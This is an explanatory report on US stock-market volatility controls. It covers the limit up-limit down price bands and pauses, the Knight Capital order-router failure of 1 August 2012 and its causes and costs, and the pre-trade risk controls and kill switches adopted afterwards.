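The share enters a limit state when the best offer in the market equals the lower band or the best bid equals the upper band. The processor marks that quote and stops updating the band. Trading can continue, so if the lower band is $95, anyone willing to pay that price can buy. The limit state ends if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers cancel their orders. The processor then calculates a new band from the latest five minutes of trades.

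If any of those orders remain after 15 seconds, the share's main exchange must declare a five-minute trading pause, and every venue stops trading the share. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders. The exchange then tries to restart trading with an auction, which gathers the orders and trades them at one price.

A share can also become stuck without entering a limit state. With a lower band of $95, the best bid might be $94.60 and the best offer $96. Nobody can sell to that buyer because the bid is outside the band, but no seller has lowered an offer to $95, which would start the 15-second clock. The plan calls this a straddle state. The main exchange may, but need not, declare a pause if trading is sufficiently unusual. Its staff can judge whether a wide gap is normal for a rarely traded share or a sign of trouble.

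### What has changed since 2012

The SEC has approved several changes to the plan, mostly to the opening, the close and the restart after a pause.

| Feature | As approved in 2012 | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| First reference price when no ordinary trade opens the share | Midpoint between the opening bid and offer | Previous day's closing price, from July 2016 |
| Restart after a pause | Any venue could resume after ten minutes if the main exchange had not reopened the share | Other venues wait for the main exchange's auction, from November 2017 |
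| Band from 9:30 to 9:45 a.m. | Double the usual percentage | Usual percentage, from February 2020 |
| Band from 3:35 to 4:00 p.m. | Double the usual percentage | Double only for tier 1 and for tier 2 shares at $3.00 or less, from February 2020 |

Cboe's guide gives the same five-minute average, 1 percent threshold, 15-second limit state, five-minute pause and percentages for each tier as the 2012 plan. A $100 share in tier 1 therefore has a 5 percent band until 3:35 p.m. and a 10 percent band for the last 25 minutes.

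The change to the opening removed the sudden halving of the band at 9:45, which had sent some shares into limit states because traders had not yet adjusted their quotes. More than 21 percent of all limit states and pauses came in the five minutes after the band narrowed, according to figures that the SEC (2019) cited in its order on the change. Past data suggested that with the narrower band in place from the open, the number of ordinary shares entering a limit state in the first 15 minutes could rise from 1.3 to 5.5 a day. The exchanges expected a smaller increase, because traders would learn to quote within the band. The same order made LULD permanent.

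The auction after a pause has its own price limits. If a lower band of $95 led to the pause, the auction price can at first go no lower than $90.25, which is 5 percent below the band. If the exchange cannot match the orders within that limit, it extends the auction by five minutes and lowers the limit by another $4.75, to $85.50. Further extensions work in the same way. If a technical fault keeps the main exchange from reopening the share, other exchanges may resume trading it once they receive a new band, but no sooner than ten minutes after the pause began.

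These rules apply during regular trading hours. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) added temporary price bands for overnight trading.

### Five minutes and 40 seconds in a $100 share

In a hypothetical case under the current rules, a tier 1 share has traded at about $100 for the five minutes before 11:00 a.m. Several selling programs then send limit orders at $90 for a total of 20,000 shares. Sixteen seconds after the market has absorbed them, a second, larger wave of orders arrives.

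| Time | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The reference price is $100.00 and the band is $95.00 to $105.00. | Processor |
| 11:00:01 | The 20,000 shares meet bids for 12,000 at $95.00 or more. The next bid is $94.60. | Trading firms' programs and exchange computers |
| 11:00:02 | The exchanges display the other 8,000 shares at $95.00. A limit state begins and the band freezes. | Exchange computers and processor |
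| 11:00:09 | Buyers have taken all 8,000 shares. The limit state ends after seven seconds. | Mostly programs, perhaps some people |
| 11:00:09 | The new reference price is $99.25 and the band is $94.29 to $104.21. | Processor |
| 11:00:25 | Sellers offer another 50,000 shares. Bids down to $94.29 take 15,000, and a second limit state begins. | Programs, exchange computers and processor |
| 11:00:40 | Buyers have taken 10,000 more, but 25,000 remain on offer at $94.29. The main exchange declares a pause. | Exchange, with no discretion |
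| 11:00:40 to 11:05:40 | Traders enter, change and cancel orders, but nothing trades. | People and programs |
| 11:05:40 | The auction restarts trading at $91.00. The new band is $86.45 to $95.55. | Exchange computer |

The reference price of $99.25 is the average of 400 trades in the five minutes before 11:00:09, 300 averaging $100 and 100 averaging $97. Under the new band, the bid at $94.60 is valid again, so it can trade when the second wave comes. The 30-second minimum keeps that band in place until at least 11:00:39, and by then the second limit state has frozen it. The auction price of $91.00 is within the first auction limit of about $89.58, which is 5 percent below $94.29.

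People have few chances to intervene before the pause. Someone already watching the share might buy at $95.00 in the first seven seconds, but most of the buying would have to come from programs or orders already prepared. Once the 15 seconds run out, the plan requires the exchange to pause the share, so no official makes that decision. A portfolio manager then has five minutes to check for news, call a broker or cancel an order.

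If the sellers at 11:00:02 had cancelled their remaining orders instead, the best offer might have been $96 and the best bid $94.60. The share would then have been in a straddle state, and staff at its main exchange could have decided whether to pause trading. Trading firms also decide in advance whether an exchange should move an order to the edge of the band or reject it.

The exchanges and FINRA wrote the plan, and the SEC approved it. The exchanges and FINRA run it through a committee with one representative from each member, according to the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*. Each main exchange wrote its own procedures for reopening trading in a share and for deciding when a straddle state justifies a pause. The SEC has the final say on changes to the plan. In its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024), it rejected an amendment that the exchanges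 had filed the year before.

### Why the exchanges chose a band as well as a pause

A band's main advantage is that it acts before a bad trade takes place. The 2010 pilot paused a stock only after a trade at or beyond its threshold, so at least one investor received a bad price before the pause began. With a band, a sell order has to wait if there is no bid in the permitted range. This should leave fewer trades to cancel, and traders can be more confident that their own will stand.

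The SEC also expected quotes to be a more reliable trigger than trades. One trade can be a mistake, but a limit state lasts 15 seconds only if an offer stays at the lower band without enough buyers to take it. If a few market makers have withdrawn only briefly, new bids can arrive within that time and trading can continue. The SEC argued that this 15-second test allowed narrower bands than the pilot's thresholds without a large increase in pauses.

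If a company announces that its main product has failed, its shares may really be worth 40 percent less, and a 5 percent band on its own would hold up sales that both sides want to make. The pause and auction deal with this because the auction price can be well outside the old band, so the price can still reach its new level, though more slowly.

NYSE staff simulated the bands on data from 6 May 2010. Accenture's worst five-minute fall that day was 99.98 percent, and with the bands it might have been 6.43 percent. For tier 1 shares above $1, the bands would have eliminated all five-minute moves of more than 10 percent in either direction. The simulation left out limit states and pauses, and it could not show how knowing about the bands would have changed traders' behaviour. Some of the firms that withdrew that afternoon might have kept bidding if they had worried less about cancelled trades.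 Others might have withdrawn sooner, for fear of holding shares they could not sell during a pause.

SEC staff simulated how often the rules would interrupt trading. The first simulation, which used somewhat different rules, produced slightly more than one pause in a large index share every four days. The second used the proposed rules and produced only one in three months. This suggested that pauses would be rare on ordinary days, but it left open how many would occur at once in a crisis.

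### Objections to the plan

The SEC received 18 comment letters on the plan. Ten generally supported it, and six accepted its aims but objected to details. The other two, from CME and Wunsch Auction Associates, opposed it.

CME thought the plan was too complicated and poorly coordinated with other markets. If trading in many large companies paused at once, nobody could calculate an accurate value for the S&P 500, and the futures and funds based on it would be harder to price. CME preferred market-wide halts combined with automatic controls such as its own Stop Logic. The SEC accepted that pauses in many shares could disrupt indexes, but it thought investors in individual companies needed protection too. CME's concern about simultaneous pauses was reasonable, and the SEC invited further comments on it during the pilot.

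The industry disagreed about how long the limit state should last. The fund company Vanguard and the Investment Company Institute, which represents fund companies, wanted 30 seconds. The institute argued that 15 seconds was too short for most investors to understand what had happened and react. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers and banks, and two others wanted five seconds, arguing that modern trading systems could restore liquidity in that time. The exchanges kept 15 seconds as a compromise. Even 30 seconds would hardly have helped anyone who has to read the news before deciding, and the difference mattered more to trading programs and to professionals already watching the share.

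Several commenters wanted a reference price that was simpler or harder to distort. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, proposed weighting each trade by its size. With a simple average, a trader could move the reference price by splitting an order into many small trades. Suppose one trade of 9,000 shares takes place at $100 and ten trades of 100 shares take place at $95. The simple average is about $95.45, although 90 percent of the shares changed hands at $100. Weighted by size, the average is $99.50. The exchanges replied that a simple average reduces the effect of a mistaken trade. That is true of a single large error, which counts only once, but a series of small trades at a bad price moves a simple average more than a size-weighted one.

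Others wanted to use the opening price or the previous day's close, as futures markets did, because a fixed reference price is easier to follow. But a band around a fixed price would stop trading in a share that fell steadily all day as readily as in one that collapsed in seconds. The exchanges chose a moving average so that the band could follow gradual changes. SIFMA also noticed that the 1 percent threshold makes the band narrower than it looks. If the average slips from $100 to $99.05, it has moved less than 1 percent, so the old band remains in force and the lower limit of $95 is only about 4.1 percent below the average.

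Six commenters did not want the bands to apply at the end of the day, when many funds must trade and closing prices matter most. A late pause could also make exchanges close a share at different times. The original plan already doubled the bands for the last 25 minutes, and the exchanges declined to adjust them further before they had experience from the pilot. Commenters also warned that a share could be stuck indefinitely in a straddle state, with no valid bid. The exchanges first replied that sellers would usually lower their offers until a limit state began, but in May 2012 they amended the plan to add the power to declare a pause manually. That power has not removed the problem, since a later study for the SEC found more than 140 straddle states a day lasting longer than five minutes.

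Another concern was the processor, which until then had only passed on data from the exchanges and would now calculate the bands that determined which trades were legal. SIFMA wanted it to be able to detect faulty or delayed data and stop publishing bands. The broker Themis Trading asked whether firms with computers beside an exchange could calculate a new band before the processor published it and use that head start against slower traders. The exchanges answered that the processor was well suited to the job and that they would monitor it during the pilot.

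Brokers and investors also wanted a say in running the plan. The exchanges at first thought an advisory committee was unnecessary, but they agreed to one in the final version. Its members can give their views before a decision but cannot vote.

The SEC left many of these questions to the pilot, including how long a limit state should last and how to calculate the reference price. It accepted the exchanges' judgment for the time being and required them to supply data on every band, limit state and pause. It also expected the exchanges to drop their own single-stock controls, such as NYSE's liquidity replenishment points, once LULD was running.

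The exchanges planned to start LULD on 4 February 2013 but postponed it to 8 April. At first it applied only to tier 1, and not in the first 15 minutes or the last 25 minutes of the day. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, a bulletin for investors, gave 8 October 2013 as the starting date for all other shares. Knight Capital, which had written to the SEC in support of the plan, had its software failure on 1 August 2012, eight months before the price bands took effect.

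## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended orders, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker and market maker in Jersey City. It handled orders for retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade and Scottrade, and in 2011 and 2012 it accounted for about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a fault in one of its systems turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

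The main source on the fault is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay by a web engineer, warned against treating the order as a post-mortem, an engineers' account of how a failure happened. The warning is fair because the SEC had to show that Knight broke a rule. Its order describes the software and missing controls in detail but includes little about what Knight's staff knew and thought that morning. Press reports fill part of the gap, though many of them rely on unnamed sources.

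### Old code on the eighth server

NYSE was starting its Retail Liquidity Program that day, a scheme in which trading firms would compete to offer small investors slightly better prices. The SEC had approved it on 3 July, which left firms about four weeks to prepare. At least two of Knight's competitors decided not to write new software for the first day, according to *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* (2012). Knight wrote the software and installed it in SMARS, its automatic order router.

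Knight's order router, SMARS, split a customer's order, which Knight called the parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges and other venues. To buy 500 shares, it might send five child orders for 100 shares each. SMARS alone accounted for 1 percent or more of US share trading.

SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. An order could still activate it. The commentary *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* describes Knight's decision to leave it on the servers as arguably the first of three failures.

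When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares that its child orders had traded. Once the total reached the size of the parent order, Power Peg stopped sending orders. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier step in SMARS to use it in another application, which left Power Peg without a working counter. Knight did not retest Power Peg afterwards, so it did not discover the fault.

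Orders sent to SMARS carried a flag that had once activated Power Peg when set to "yes". Knight reused this flag for the NYSE program, so that "yes" would now start the new code. This was safe only if Knight removed Power Peg from every server, as it intended to do.

SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the same flag started Power Peg.

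### Why an order never counted as filled

Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares and the router sends child orders for 100 shares at a time. The table compares a router with a working counter to one whose count stays at zero.

| Child orders filled | Shares actually bought | Working counter: shares still needed | Broken counter: shares still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 2 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
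| 5 | 500 | 0, so the router stops | 500, so the router continues |
| 6 | 600 | – | 500 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | – | 500 |

The broken router kept ordering another 500 shares, however many it had already bought. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

The 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. That is about 100 shares a trade, 19,000 trades for each customer order and nearly 1,500 trades a second. In the first hour, a fund manager in San Francisco told Reuters that stocks were trading "like millions of shares, 100 shares at a time".

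By the end of the 45 minutes, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, having sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back. The two sides nearly balanced, so a fall in the whole market would have cost Knight little. The S&P 500 ended the day down 0.3 percent, and a fall of that size would have lost Knight about $1 million on the $350 million difference.

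Knight lost money mainly because its own orders had moved the prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10 percent. A buyer whose orders lift a share from $20 to $22 might pay $21 on average, then lose $1 on each share once the buying stops and the price returns to $20. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) gave a similar explanation the next day.

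Goldman Sachs agreed to take over the positions at a discount, so Knight did not have to close them in the market. Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million and later reported $457.6 million. The SEC put the loss at over $460 million, about 7 percent of the combined value of the positions.

### Ninety-seven emails and a failed repair

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, customer orders for the early session triggered automatic internal emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff had been sent 97 of them by the open. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them afterwards to find the cause. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the losses.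 But the wording may not have alarmed a reader who knew that Knight had retired Power Peg nine years earlier.

The SEC's order and two press accounts outline the morning. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, reports the volume figures from an analysis of NYSE trading. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes the Wall Street Journal on the time of the first telephone call.

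| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | The first of the 97 emails goes out. |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the eighth server begins to send surplus orders. |
| 9:33 | NYSE volume is 116 percent above the average of the previous seven days. |
| About 9:35 | NYSE officials telephone Knight. |
| 9:58 | Volume peaks at about six times the average. |
| About 10:15 | The surplus orders have stopped, and volume is close to the average. |

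Senior Knight employees also noticed at the open that positions were building up in an account called the 33 Account. The account held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order, along with positions from several other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. They were watching PMON, Knight's main tool for monitoring risk. PMON sent no alerts and did not display each account's limit, so users had to know the limit already. On busy mornings it also ran late and its figures became inaccurate.

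The technology team then looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. According to Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*, Knight's staff went through eight sets of software before they found it. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That put those servers in the same condition as the eighth, so further customer orders activated Power Peg on them too. The SEC did not give the time of this step, so it is unclear whether it explains the peak at 9:58.

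### Who stopped it, and what kept Knight from doing so sooner

Accounts differ on who ended the trading. The SEC's order refers only to the time when "Knight stopped sending the orders". *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* reports that NYSE shut down Knight's trading after about 45 minutes. The Wall Street Journal's sources also said that NYSE cut the firm off, after having to call it several times. Both versions may be partly right, because SMARS sent orders to more than one venue and NYSE could refuse only the orders it received.

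NYSE traced the problem to Knight within minutes but was slow to act because it had limited authority. Most of its powers over erratic trading depended on sharp price moves, but the trouble at Knight first appeared as heavy volume.

Knight owned the servers and could have disconnected SMARS without asking anyone's permission or knowing what was causing the unintended orders. Traders at other firms were astonished that it took so long to stop them. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed firm until the year before, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two would have surprised him. Howard Tai of the research firm Aite Group said that every firm he had worked for had an automatic kill switch, which stops a firm's trading at once.

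Knight's staff tried to repair the system before they stopped it. The firm had no supervisory procedures for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that its technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without such guidance, disconnecting is a hard decision for an individual employee, because it interrupts service to customers and a delay may seem harmless to someone who expects to find the fault within a minute.

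The case shows that a firm can own a system, be able to shut it off and see early that something is wrong, yet still fail to stop it quickly. Someone also has to decide to stop the system before anyone understands the fault. The case is weaker evidence that people are too slow to control such systems at all. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so at that rate disconnecting SMARS after NYSE's call at 9:35 would have limited it to about $50 million. That is still a serious loss, but Knight would probably have survived it without a rescue.

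An automatic limit could have blocked the orders sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. That morning, Knight added an average of about $2.5 million to its unwanted positions every second. Even at a hundredth of that pace, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a minute and a half. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group when their losses became too large, but it had nothing similar for the whole firm.

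SMARS also had no check comparing the orders it sent with the orders it received, which would have revealed thousands going out for each one that came in. Knight limited the price of each order to 9.5 percent above the best offer for purchases, or below the best bid for sales. The limit did not apply to orders like the 212, which Knight had received before the open and meant for the opening auction. Even if it had, it would not have stopped large numbers of orders at ordinary prices.

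Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, disliked the idea of market kill switches because they might shut down all of a firm's trading when only one part of it had failed, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims*. His objection has some force for a firm that handled a tenth of US share trading. A switch that covered only SMARS would have met his objection, but the staff first had to know that SMARS was the source of the unintended orders.

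### Why the pauses for single shares did little

The single-share pauses of 2010 were still in force, but they did not apply during the first 15 minutes of trading, which ended at 9:45. Even after that, Knight could buy or sell a great many shares of a heavily traded company such as General Electric, which was among those affected, without moving the price far enough to trigger a pause.

*Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*, a Reuters report by Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak, lists five stocks in which trading paused that morning: Corelogic, China Cord Blood, Kronos Worldwide, Trinity Industries and Molycorp. More than 5.7 million Molycorp shares traded in the first 45 minutes, at prices between $14.35 and $17.50, compared with about 2.65 million in a usual full day. Wizzard, a small software company, rose from $3.50 at the previous close to $14.76 but was not among the five.

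A pause also stops trading in one share but not the firm sending the orders. While Molycorp was paused, SMARS could still trade the other 153 stocks. Schapiro, however, said that the pauses and the clearer rules on cancelled trades had "helped to limit its impact", according to CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's note on her statement. The pauses can have had that effect in only a few of the 154 stocks, though the cancellation rules mattered more. Price bands in force from the open would have prevented the most extreme prices, but Knight could still have bought and sold at the wrong rate inside them.

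### The trades that stood

NYSE reviewed about 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six of them. It used a cut-off of 30 percent from the opening price, much wider than the guidelines of 3 to 10 percent for errors in single shares. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* gives the cut-off for Wizzard as $4.68, which implies an opening price of about $3.60. The exchange cancelled a Wizzard trade at $14.76 but let one at $4.60 stand, because it was only about 28 percent above the opening price. Every trade in the other stocks stood, even where Knight's orders had moved the price by 10 or 20 percent.

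Exchanges had been more lenient with Knight a decade earlier. On 3 June 2002, Joyce's first day at the firm, a trader tried to sell about a million shares of a penny stock but, because of a software fault, sold Knight's own shares instead. Their price fell to 14 cents. Officials agreed to cancel the trades, and Knight lost almost nothing, according to a Bloomberg article quoted on the blog It's a Weird Weird Weird World (2012).

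Joyce argued in September 2012 for another look at the rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012) quotes him as saying "There's no reason to put a firm at risk" because someone there had made a big mistake. There is a case for this view. Some traders on the other side had spotted the strange orders and traded to profit from them, so cancelling their trades would have taken back a windfall. Knight's bankruptcy would also have hurt customers and trading partners who had no part in the error.

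Schapiro thought that Knight should bear the cost. She told the brokers' association SIFMA that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses from their technology mistakes", according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. The events of 6 May 2010 supported her position, because market makers had withdrawn that day partly because they could not tell which trades would stand. If exchanges had cancelled millions of trades made at moderate prices to rescue Knight, market makers would have had the same reason to withdraw the next time prices moved strangely, and firms would have had less reason to test their software.

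The SEC recorded that Knight's orders caused some other investors to receive worse prices and some to receive better ones. An investor who bought Wizzard at $4.60 had no more remedy than Knight did.

### Rescue, sale and penalty

Knight's shares closed at $10.33 on 31 July. They fell by about a third on the day of the failure and by another 63 percent the next day, to $2.58. Citigroup, Fidelity and Vanguard sent their orders elsewhere. By Friday some customers had returned and short-term financing had kept the firm open, but it needed a lasting solution by Monday.

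On Monday 6 August, six firms invested $400 million in Knight. They were the trading firm Getco, the investment company Blackstone, the brokers TD Ameritrade and Stifel Nicolaus, and the investment banks Jefferies and Stephens. In return they received preferred stock that they could convert into about 267 million ordinary shares, at roughly $1.50 a share. The deal gave them most of the company. Knight Capital Group (2012) acknowledged that, without the investment, the loss of confidence among its customers and trading partners would have threatened its ability to continue.

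Less than a year after the failure, on 1 July 2013, Knight merged with Getco to form KCG Holdings, in a deal worth $1.4 billion according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). Joyce resigned as executive chairman two days after the merger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013).

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, about 2.6 percent of what the error had cost it. The SEC (2013) also censured the firm. This was the SEC's first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges. Most of the violations involved missing controls, but Knight had also sold shares short without first arranging to borrow them and had marked those orders as ordinary sales.

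The rule had been in force for a year before the failure, and Knight believed it was complying. Its compliance department had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 Joyce signed the annual certificate the rule requires, but because of a drafting error he did not notice, he certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

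Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks ran a weekend test with artificial data and mistakenly kept using the data to produce quotes on Monday morning. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for guarding only against exact repeats of past errors.

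The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed new code, how it controlled its order routers and how its staff should respond to an incident. The consultant also had to examine whether the firm's overall capital limits could automatically block orders before they reached the market.

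## Controls inside trading firms and exchanges after Knight

In January 2010, more than three months before the Flash Crash, the SEC proposed the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which Knight later broke. The rule was meant to end a practice called naked access. Every order that reaches an exchange carries a broker's identifier. Some brokers lent their identifiers to customers such as hedge funds, whose orders went to the exchange without passing through the brokers' computers. The brokers were legally responsible for every trade but might be unable to see or stop the orders. Some relied on the customer's assurance that it had its own controls.

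The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, which adopted the rule requiring pre-trade controls in November 2010, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the program has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches an exchange, without anyone having to notice the fault. The SEC required these checks for a broker's own trading as well as its customers'. Brokers had to comply from July 2011, but the SEC extended the deadline for some requirements to the end of November.

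### What the market access rule requires

A broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and its systems must block orders that would exceed either limit. Suppose a customer with a $10 million limit has bought $9.5 million of shares and has another $400,000 of orders waiting at exchanges. A new order for $200,000 would bring the total to $10.1 million, so the broker's computer rejects it. If the computer left out the waiting orders, the total would be $9.7 million and the new order would go through, and the customer would exceed the limit once the waiting orders traded.

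The broker must also block orders that look like mistakes, including orders with an unreasonable price or size, a run of orders that becomes unreasonable over a short period, and orders that appear to repeat earlier ones. It must keep unauthorised people off the trading systems, block orders in securities that a customer is not allowed to trade, and immediately report each completed trade to surveillance staff.

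The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so that a customer cannot loosen the checks on its own orders. A narrow exception covers customers that are themselves registered brokers and know more about the person placing the order. In April 2014, according to National Law Review, SEC staff explained that a broker could hand over specific regulatory controls to another broker by contract only if that broker was better placed to run them and was not trading for its own account. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls are effective, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

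The SEC set no numerical limits. It requires thresholds to be "appropriate" and controls to be "reasonably designed", and each broker decides what that means for its business. A single number would hardly suit both a small broker and one that handles a tenth of the market. But a firm can choose a poor limit, or fail to connect a good one to any system, and still believe that it complies.

### What a capital threshold would have done at Knight

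In 45 minutes, Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, purchases and short sales combined, and lost about 7 percent of that amount. The table shows the effect of a limit that blocked further orders, assuming the positions grew steadily and the loss stayed at 7 percent.

| Limit on purchases plus short sales | Time until it blocks orders | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Less than 1 second | $140,000 |
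| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
| No limit | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The estimated losses under the smaller limits are probably too high, because smaller purchases would have moved prices less. Even a $1 billion limit would have cut Knight's loss by about 85 percent.

How a limit counts positions matters as much as its size. Knight's purchases exceeded its short sales by only about $350 million, so a $400 million limit on the difference between them might never have blocked an order.

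Limits are harder to set than they look in the table. A firm-wide limit tight enough to stop the SMARS router within seconds could also have stopped Knight's ordinary business on a busy morning. Separate limits for each system or account avoid much of this problem. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit on the 33 Account to the order system, it might have had to raise the limit to avoid false alarms, because the account had several uses. Even a $100 million limit would have blocked the orders within a minute.

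The check that SMARS lacked, comparing orders sent with orders received, would have worked sooner and required no decision about capital.

Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but the limits did not count orders that were still waiting to trade. Its compliance reviews were unlikely to find such gaps. According to the SEC, the written procedures did not require staff to check whether Knight could reject duplicate orders or orders beyond a firm-wide threshold, and staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed. Until July 2012, Knight's description of its controls omitted the trading desk that had lost $7.5 million by using test data in October 2011.

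When Knight settled the case, Daniel Hawke of the SEC's enforcement division said brokers must look at each part of each system and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions" (SEC, 2013). The law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to study the order closely because the SEC had not yet issued formal guidance on Rule 15c3-5 (*Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*).

### Kill switches and who may press them

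A kill switch immediately cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology* reports that an industry group of exchanges, brokers and investors recommended kill switches in a letter on 28 September 2012, four days before the SEC held a public roundtable on trading technology. One suggestion was that an exchange should halt a broker's trading when the broker's volume passed a preset threshold.

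The panellists all liked the idea of a kill switch but did not agree on a design, according to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*. Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be better than one that adjusted to conditions. The panellists wanted several layers and thresholds to keep the switch from going off at the wrong time, and they wanted the exchange and the firm to talk before it went off. Anna Ewing, Nasdaq's chief information officer, warned against thinking of it as "the big red easy button", according to MacSweeney's *It's Time to Get Serious About Software Testing, Says SEC Roundtable*.

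Their caution was understandable, since cutting off a healthy market maker removes bids that other investors need. But talking takes time that Knight did not have. An automatic threshold avoids the delay, though either a software fault or an unusually busy day can trigger it.

BATS Global Markets, an exchange company, already had a kill switch when Nasdaq introduced one on 1 March 2014. Nasdaq's switch was optional and free, according to SEC (2014). A firm sets an exposure limit and receives warnings as its trades approach the limit. If it exceeds the limit, Nasdaq's system disables the connections through which the firm sends orders and cancels its open orders. To resume, the firm must ask Nasdaq to reactivate it and explain what went wrong and how it solved the problem, according to Compliance Week.

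A firm can also use a kill switch before it reaches any limit. On a Nasdaq options exchange, for example, a member can send a message that cancels its orders and blocks new ones until the exchange lets it trade again, according to Federal Register (2019).

In 2020 NYSE proposed optional limits on a firm's total daily exposure and on the size and value of each order. The firm chooses in advance whether a breach makes NYSE's computer send a warning, block new orders, or block new orders and cancel existing ones. The firm can also tell NYSE to cancel its orders at any time.

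A clearing firm settles a trading firm's transactions and bears the loss if the trading firm cannot pay, so it has a strong reason to intervene when the trading firm's program goes wrong. According to the rule text that NYSE filed with the SEC, the clearing firm can direct NYSE to cancel the trading firm's orders only if the trading firm has authorised it to do so. After an automatic block, NYSE needs the trading firm's consent before it lets the firm trade again, and also the clearing firm's consent if the trading firm has asked for that.

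Under these rules, the trading firm or its clearing firm decides when to stop trading, either in the moment or in advance by setting a limit. The rules do not require exchange staff to judge whether a firm's orders look wrong, even though NYSE officials saw the problem at Knight within minutes. NYSE also said its controls were "meant to supplement, and not replace" a firm's own (Federal Register, 2020).

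Exchange controls cannot replace a firm's own controls, partly because only the firm can add up all the orders it sends. An exchange counts only its own trades, and Nasdaq leaves out orders that it passes on to other exchanges. If a firm sets a $100 million limit at each of five exchanges, it could build up $500 million of positions before all five cut it off. At Knight's pace, that would take more than three minutes.

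Knight's chief executive objected that a switch could shut down a whole firm. NYSE's version partly avoids this problem, because a firm can divide its orders under separate identifiers beforehand and cancel only the orders under one identifier.

### Detailed rules in Europe, general principles in the United States

Exchanges have faulty software too, and the SEC addressed it with Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which it proposed in March 2013 and adopted in November 2014. The rule requires exchanges, clearinghouses, larger alternative trading venues and the processors that publish market data to have policies for designing, testing, maintaining and monitoring their critical systems. The law firm WilmerHale noted that several of the SEC's criticisms of Knight resembled these requirements, including its failure to retest old code and to have a second technician check an installation.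 But Regulation SCI did not cover brokers in general, so order routers such as Knight's SMARS remained subject to the market access rule.

The European Union wrote more detailed rules for trading firms. Since January 2018, MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately withdraw all their unexecuted orders. Firms must also test their algorithms with each trading venue's systems, simulate extreme but plausible market conditions, and assess their own compliance every year. Britain kept these requirements after leaving the EU, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. The US market access rule sets out what a broker's controls must prevent, but does not specifically require a kill switch.

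Cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades. At Knight, many orders traded almost immediately, so cancelling the few still waiting would have achieved little unless Knight also stopped SMARS from sending more.

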